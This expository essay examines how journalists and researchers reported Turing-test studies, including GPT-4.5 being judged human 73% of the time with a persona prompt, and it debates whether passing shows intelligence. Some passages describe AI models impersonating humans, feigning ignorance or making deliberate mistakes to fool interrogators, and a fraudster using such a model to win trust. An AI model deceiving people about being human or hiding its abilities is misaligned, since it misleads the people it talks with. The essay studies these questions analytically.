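Journalists drew opposite conclusions in 2023. After AI21 Labs published the results of its two-minute game, *Los ChatGPT de moda todavía no son «inteligentes»* (Alvy, 2023), on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, argued that machines were not yet as intelligent as people, because players had spotted the bots 60% of the time. Three weeks later, Fortune (2023) stated as fact that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot LaMDA had passed the Turing test. The AI21 figures gave that claim little support, since the bots passed in 40% of games and people in 73%. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* was more careful, predicting a pass within a few years but warning that it would be some evidence of intelligence, not decisive evidence.

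The March 2025 preprint, in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, attracted much more confident headlines. Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* described the model as "resoundingly passing", though it also warned that the study had not yet been peer reviewed and quoted Jones's qualification "with the persona prompt". eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges* described the participants as nearly 300 students, but more than half were paid participants from Prolific.

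Tom Hawking gave a fuller account in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, including the work that went into the prompt. Jones told him that typos were hard to get right, because a model told to make spelling errors puts one in every word. Hawking also warned readers that the test isn't designed to detect machine intelligence. But he didn't mention how long the conversations lasted or how the model did without the persona.

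After the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in May 2026, the university's press release gave all the main conditions. News articles gave fewer. Examples are Bradley's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (2026), Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) and InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose headline means "73% of people did not recognise AI". The table shows what each account of an experiment included.

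| Report | Time limit | Persona prompt | Win rate without persona | Who the interrogators were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvy, on the 2023 game | No | No | Does not apply | Online players |
| Popular Science, on the 2025 preprint | No | Yes | No | No |
| UC San Diego, on the 2026 paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Students and online participants |
| Bradley, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rao, June 2026 | Only "short interactions" | In a picture caption | No | No |
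| InternetUA, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Reporters left out the win rate without the persona more often than any other detail, likely in part because Jones and Bergen left it out of their abstracts. In the preprint's abstract, they gave the five-minute length, the persona prompt and the 73% win rate, but the only low scores they listed were those of ELIZA and GPT-4o. A reporter had to read further to learn that GPT-4.5's win rate dropped to 36% without the persona.

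Bradley handled the conclusion well, writing that the results came from a very specific set of circumstances and that the prompt may have steered the model toward a conversational style rather than revealed general intelligence. But Bradley called the study a preprint three weeks after its publication and described only the five-minute games. InternetUA also left out the 15-minute games, which are Jones and Bergen's main answer to the complaint that five minutes is too short. Its report attributes to the scientists a caveat about the test's subjectivity that closely resembles one Bradley had written two days earlier.

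The Ukrainian headline gives the result as 73% of people instead of 73% of games. That would normally be a mistake, but it does little harm here because the study paired each interrogator with the persona version of GPT-4.5 only once, so the number of games is nearly the same as the number of people.

A more serious mistake was to misread Turing's forecast. His 70% referred to correct verdicts, so his threshold for mistaken ones was 30%. Hawking wrote in Popular Science that a computer now fools people 70% of the time, as Turing had predicted, only 25 years late. Alvy likewise looked forward to the bots in AI21's game fooling people 70% of the time instead of 40%, but they had already exceeded Turing's threshold when Alvy called them unintelligent.

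### How the researchers worded their claims

Jones and Bergen titled their 2023 paper *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Their 2024 title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, went beyond their data. They acknowledge in the abstract that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human less often than they did real people.

The title of the 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, fitted its data better but didn't specify which Turing test the models had passed. The PNAS title is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Jones and Bergen had already used that description of the test in the preprint's abstract, so the new title mostly brought the headline claim into line with the abstract. They changed the abstract more, and now conclude that AI systems can imitate people "in short interactions" and add that the results raise questions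 about how well the test measures intelligence.

Jones and Bergen are bolder in parts of the paper's body, where they write of passing "the original three-party Turing test", although Turing never fixed the conditions they used. Jones was more cautious in Popular Science, where he said that Turing is "not telling you how long it should be".

The UC San Diego release calls the conversations "brief" in one paragraph and "extended five or 15-minute conversations" in another. In the paper, Jones and Bergen use "extended" only for the 15-minute games. The release uses the word in a warning about trusting strangers online, and five minutes may well be a long chat with a stranger. But "extended" is misleading as a description of how thoroughly anyone tested the machine's mind.

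### From sounding human to matching human intelligence

Rao repeats The Independent's definition of the Turing test as a test of whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being". A 73% win rate shows that interrogators usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. To conclude that GPT-4.5 has human-level intelligence, a reader must also accept that it is indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and that any machine indistinguishable in this way is as intelligent as a person.

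Even the claim that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from people is debatable, since it beat its human rivals instead of tying with them. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from one another too. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might win most games through personality or way of expressing themselves, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. This is a fair defence of counting 73% as a pass, but it changes the claim from the machine being impossible to tell apart from people to it being more convincing than most of them.

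Whether a chatbot passes also depends on what interrogators expect. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. Those ideas can change quickly. Once people learn that a chatbot can misspell words and use slang, the same chatbot may start to fail, even though it is no less capable.

Turing's case for moving from conversation to intelligence is stronger than it may first appear. Hawking sets it out in four steps in Popular Science:

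1. Nobody can look inside another person's mind to check that the person is intelligent.
2. We nevertheless accept that other people are intelligent.
3. We do so because of how they behave.
4. If a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, we should be ready to draw the same conclusion about the machine.

A critic who accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth has to explain why the same evidence counts for a person and not for a machine. The philosopher John Searle offered an explanation in 1980 by imagining himself in a room, following written instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. To people outside, he appears to know Chinese, but he understands none of it. Jones mentions a related demand, that a machine should produce its behaviour in the right way or have the right history of interaction with the world. According to *Passed the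 Turing Test* (2024), Turing himself hoped for machines with such a history, "child machines" that people would raise like human children and that would learn to deceive an observer naturally.

These objections are about understanding, and a longer test would not answer them. They also matter less for human-level AI, which is a claim about performance. If Searle's room could translate a contract and negotiate its terms as well as a Chinese lawyer, it would do a lawyer's work whether or not anything inside it understood Chinese.

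Turing's argument is hard to apply to the short tests because they involve so little behaviour. We usually judge how intelligent somebody is by watching them learn, solve problems and recover from mistakes, often over months, rather than from a few lines of small talk. Turing favoured questions and answers because they suit almost any field of human endeavour, but few interrogators in the five-minute games tested knowledge or reasoning. The games therefore provide very little evidence about whether a machine that passed them is also indistinguishable from people in mathematics or law.

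### Are people good enough judges?

A different objection is that people see intelligence where there is none. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after the 1960s chatbot. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, covers an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society in London that marked 75 years since Turing's paper. The computer scientist Wendy Hall argued there that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled that ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked by how quickly normal people using the program became deluded about it.

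Jones and Bergen accept that their results partly confirm the objection. But Weizenbaum's users had no human to compare ELIZA with. Most interrogators who could make that comparison rejected ELIZA, so that simple kind of gullibility can't explain why GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people were.

The persona prompt is better evidence that the verdicts measured something other than intelligence. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its ability to reason. Jones and Bergen doubt that stylistic tricks explain the whole result, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They are right that slang alone would not be enough for a machine that couldn't follow a conversation. But once a machine could do that, style seems to have decided many games.

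Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. In 1950, lack of intelligence was probably the biggest obstacle to sounding human, so a test of humanlikeness could also serve as a test of intelligence. Machines have since become very good at mathematics and chess, and interrogators now look for a personality. In the UC San Diego release, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that these traits "aren't the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing imagined.

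They also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Short tests suit this question well, since many exchanges with strangers or customer service last only a few minutes. A fraudster who needs someone's trust for five minutes can use a machine that would fail a two-hour interview. Replacing a worker is harder, because a machine that chats with a customer exactly as a human agent would may still fail to correct the bill.

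### Why failing the test doesn't show that AI is weak

Alvy's headline assumes the reverse, that a machine that fails the test isn't intelligent. Turing did not accept this. In his 1950 paper, he allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and he called this a very strong objection to his game. He answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine played the game well. On this view, a pass is informative, but a machine could fail for several reasons.

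One explanation is that the machine shows too much knowledge. In the three-party study, ignorance was a good sign that a witness was human, and one interrogator explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model that answers every question correctly reveals that it is a machine, so it has to feign ignorance to pass. Turing foresaw this for arithmetic and suggested that the machine should make deliberate mistakes.

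A machine can also fail because its makers trained it to be honest. Chatbots often announce that they are AI, whatever their ability to imitate a person, and The Conversation calls such cases "false negatives". The failure of the formally worded model at Canterbury doesn't show how well it could reason, either. Jones told Popular Science that passing is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for intelligence", because an intelligent machine might fail for using the wrong slang.

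### Retire the test or make it stricter?

The speakers at the Royal Society mostly wanted to retire the test. Ball calls their judgment "fairly unanimous" in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued in the Communications of the ACM report that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. She also doubted that Turing meant his paper as a lasting standard, citing his student Robin Gandy, who remembered it as propaganda that Turing wrote quickly and with relish. Kay proposed that papers should have a half-life, and that this paper's should have been short.

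Others want to replace the Turing test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already called for a replacement in Fortune in 2023, and The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) also calls for one. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, describe a Cambridge conference on what should come next. The participants favoured testing how a model learns under constraints and what processes produce its behaviour, rather than testing for "persuasive imitation".

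Proudfoot and her colleagues at Canterbury, by contrast, want to keep the test. They think earlier studies departed from Turing's instructions and experimenters should follow them more rigorously. Rahimov and colleagues also want to keep the test but make it harder.

Stricter conditions would help if the problem is the judges. An expert with two hours is harder to fool than a student with five minutes, and a pass would cover far more of what people can do. But a machine that can solve a hard problem in seconds would have to hide this from the expert for two hours, and a more capable machine would have more to hide. A pass would therefore be strong evidence of ability, but a failure would be as hard to interpret as it is now, because the machine might have failed by seeming too capable.

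Jones and Bergen would keep the test as one kind of evidence among several. They point out that a model may do well on a fixed set of exam questions because similar ones were in its training data, whereas an interrogator can invent a new question and follow up on the answer. The test has this advantage only if interrogators actually question the model this way.

### More direct evidence

People can argue that AI has already reached human level without relying on the imitation game. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Their co-author Leon Bergen, a linguist, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test studies. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

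Chen and his co-authors rank the evidence in tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises. The lowest tier, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Frontier models, the most capable available, meet the requirements of both tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans ever make.

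The expert tier is much more relevant to human-level AI than a win rate is, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the solver sounds. Its breadth is still open to dispute, since people also work on long projects without a clear right answer. According to Daily Nous, the argument depends partly on clarifying what general intelligence is. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, faults this part of the argument. It objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two terms meant the same, and it doubts the question they ask more than their answer.
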